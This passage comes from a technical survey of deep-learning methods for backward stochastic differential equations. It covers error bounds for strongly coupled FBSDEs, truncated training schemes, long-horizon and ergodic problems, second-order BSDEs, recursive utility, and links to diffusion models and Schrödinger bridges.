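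Bender and Flierl (2026), in *A Deep BSDE Method for a Class of Strongly Coupled FBSDEs*, proved an error bound that allows strong coupling, including through Z in the drift. They assume a bounded drift, a volatility that does not depend on Z and never degenerates, and a smooth solution of the associated partial differential equation. They also cap the network's output at some K. The bound then multiplies the mismatch by e^{CK⁴}, where C is at least 1, and holds only for time steps shorter than 1/(C(1 + K⁴)). A cap that is too low excludes the true Z, and a high one makes the bound too large to be useful. In tests with 1 and 10 variables, neither covered by the earlier theorems, the error fell at close to the rate √h. But the cap in the one-variable test was 6. If the network uses the whole range up to that cap, the theorem covers only steps shorter than 1/1,297, and the finest grid had 256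 steps.

Other work changes how the networks are trained. Cheng, Li and Xiong (2026), in *Deep Truncated FBSDE Method for High-Dimensional Nonlinear PDEs and Fully Coupled FBSDEs*, let the current Y and Z drive the simulated state but ignore this dependence when updating the networks, so that training cannot lower the loss by changing the paths. They solve the backward equation along an average of earlier paths. They report better accuracy and stability than the deep BSDE method, and prove convergence under conditions that limit how errors feed back from one round to the next. Their bound includes the terminal mismatch, the gap between the averaged and current paths, and other terms. *A Posteriori Error Analysis for Decoupled Neural Approximations of Fully Coupled FBSDEs* (2026) likewise adds a control mismatch to the terminal mismatch and obtains a computable error bound.

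### Long horizons, volatility and recursive utility

A long horizon makes the constant K large and training harder. The mismatch at T affects the networks for early dates only through all the later steps, so its influence can weaken. Cheng and colleagues add a penalty at every date for the gap between the simulated Y and a network's estimate of it, which may reduce this problem, though their convergence proof does not need the penalty.

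A loss measured over single steps avoids the long chain but has a bias, which *Integration Matters for Learning PDEs with Backward SDEs* (2025) analyses. In one step the forward scheme leaves out the term ½ ∂²u/∂x² (ΔW² − h), whose mean square is of order h². A one-step loss divides each step's error by h, so the bias does not shrink with h and penalizes curvature in the solution. Summed over the whole horizon, the same terms have a mean square of only order h, but a loss measured over the whole horizon lets positive and negative errors along a path cancel.

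When a BSDE has no fixed final date, it can be solved up to a random time. *Deep BSDE Solver on Bounded Domains Part I* (2025) analyses a loss function for equations that end when the state leaves a region. In *Deep numerical schemes for systems of Ergodic BSDEs* (2026), Broux-Quemerais, Kaakai and colleagues treat forward utilities, which have no horizon, in a market that switches between regimes. They replace the infinite horizon with the time the market's state takes to reach a given level.

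Problems in which the control affects the volatility require second-order BSDEs. In 2019, Christian Beck, Weinan E and Arnulf Jentzen extended the deep method to these equations by adding networks that approximate the second derivatives of the value function. A function of 100 variables has 5,050 distinct second derivatives at each point. The error bounds of Han and Long and of Bender and Flierl do not cover second-order BSDEs.

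For recursive utility, *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Duarte and colleagues as the closest continuous-time work to its own. That study solves finance models with Epstein–Zin preferences by training networks to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, without simulating a BSDE. The 2026 paper works in discrete time and uses the certainty equivalent in the Bellman equation and in the conditions for an optimal action. The bounds above that assume a Lipschitz generator do not in general apply to Epstein–Zin utility.

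### Training generative models

Diffusion models turn random noise into images by simulating a stochastic equation, and adjusting that equation is a control problem. Adjoint matching, the fine-tuning method from the section on shadow prices, adjusts the equation so that it produces images with a higher reward. Its least-squares fit serves the same purpose as the regression in the backward scheme.

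A Schrödinger bridge is the random motion that carries one given distribution into another, for example noise into images, while departing as little as possible from a reference motion in relative entropy. Tianrong Chen, Guan-Horng Liu and Evangelos Theodorou wrote its optimality conditions as forward–backward equations in 2022. Along the optimal paths, one of these equations is a BSDE with generator −½|Z|², the entropic generator with λ = 1, and Z gives the optimal push. The terminal value of Y is unknown because the problem fixes only the distribution of X_T. The missing condition comes from a second process, associated with the motion in reverse, whose value at time t adds to Y_t to give the logarithm of the probability density of X_t. Chen and colleagues used this condition to train networks for both processes, and report image quality comparable to other generative models of the time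 on three standard collections of small images.
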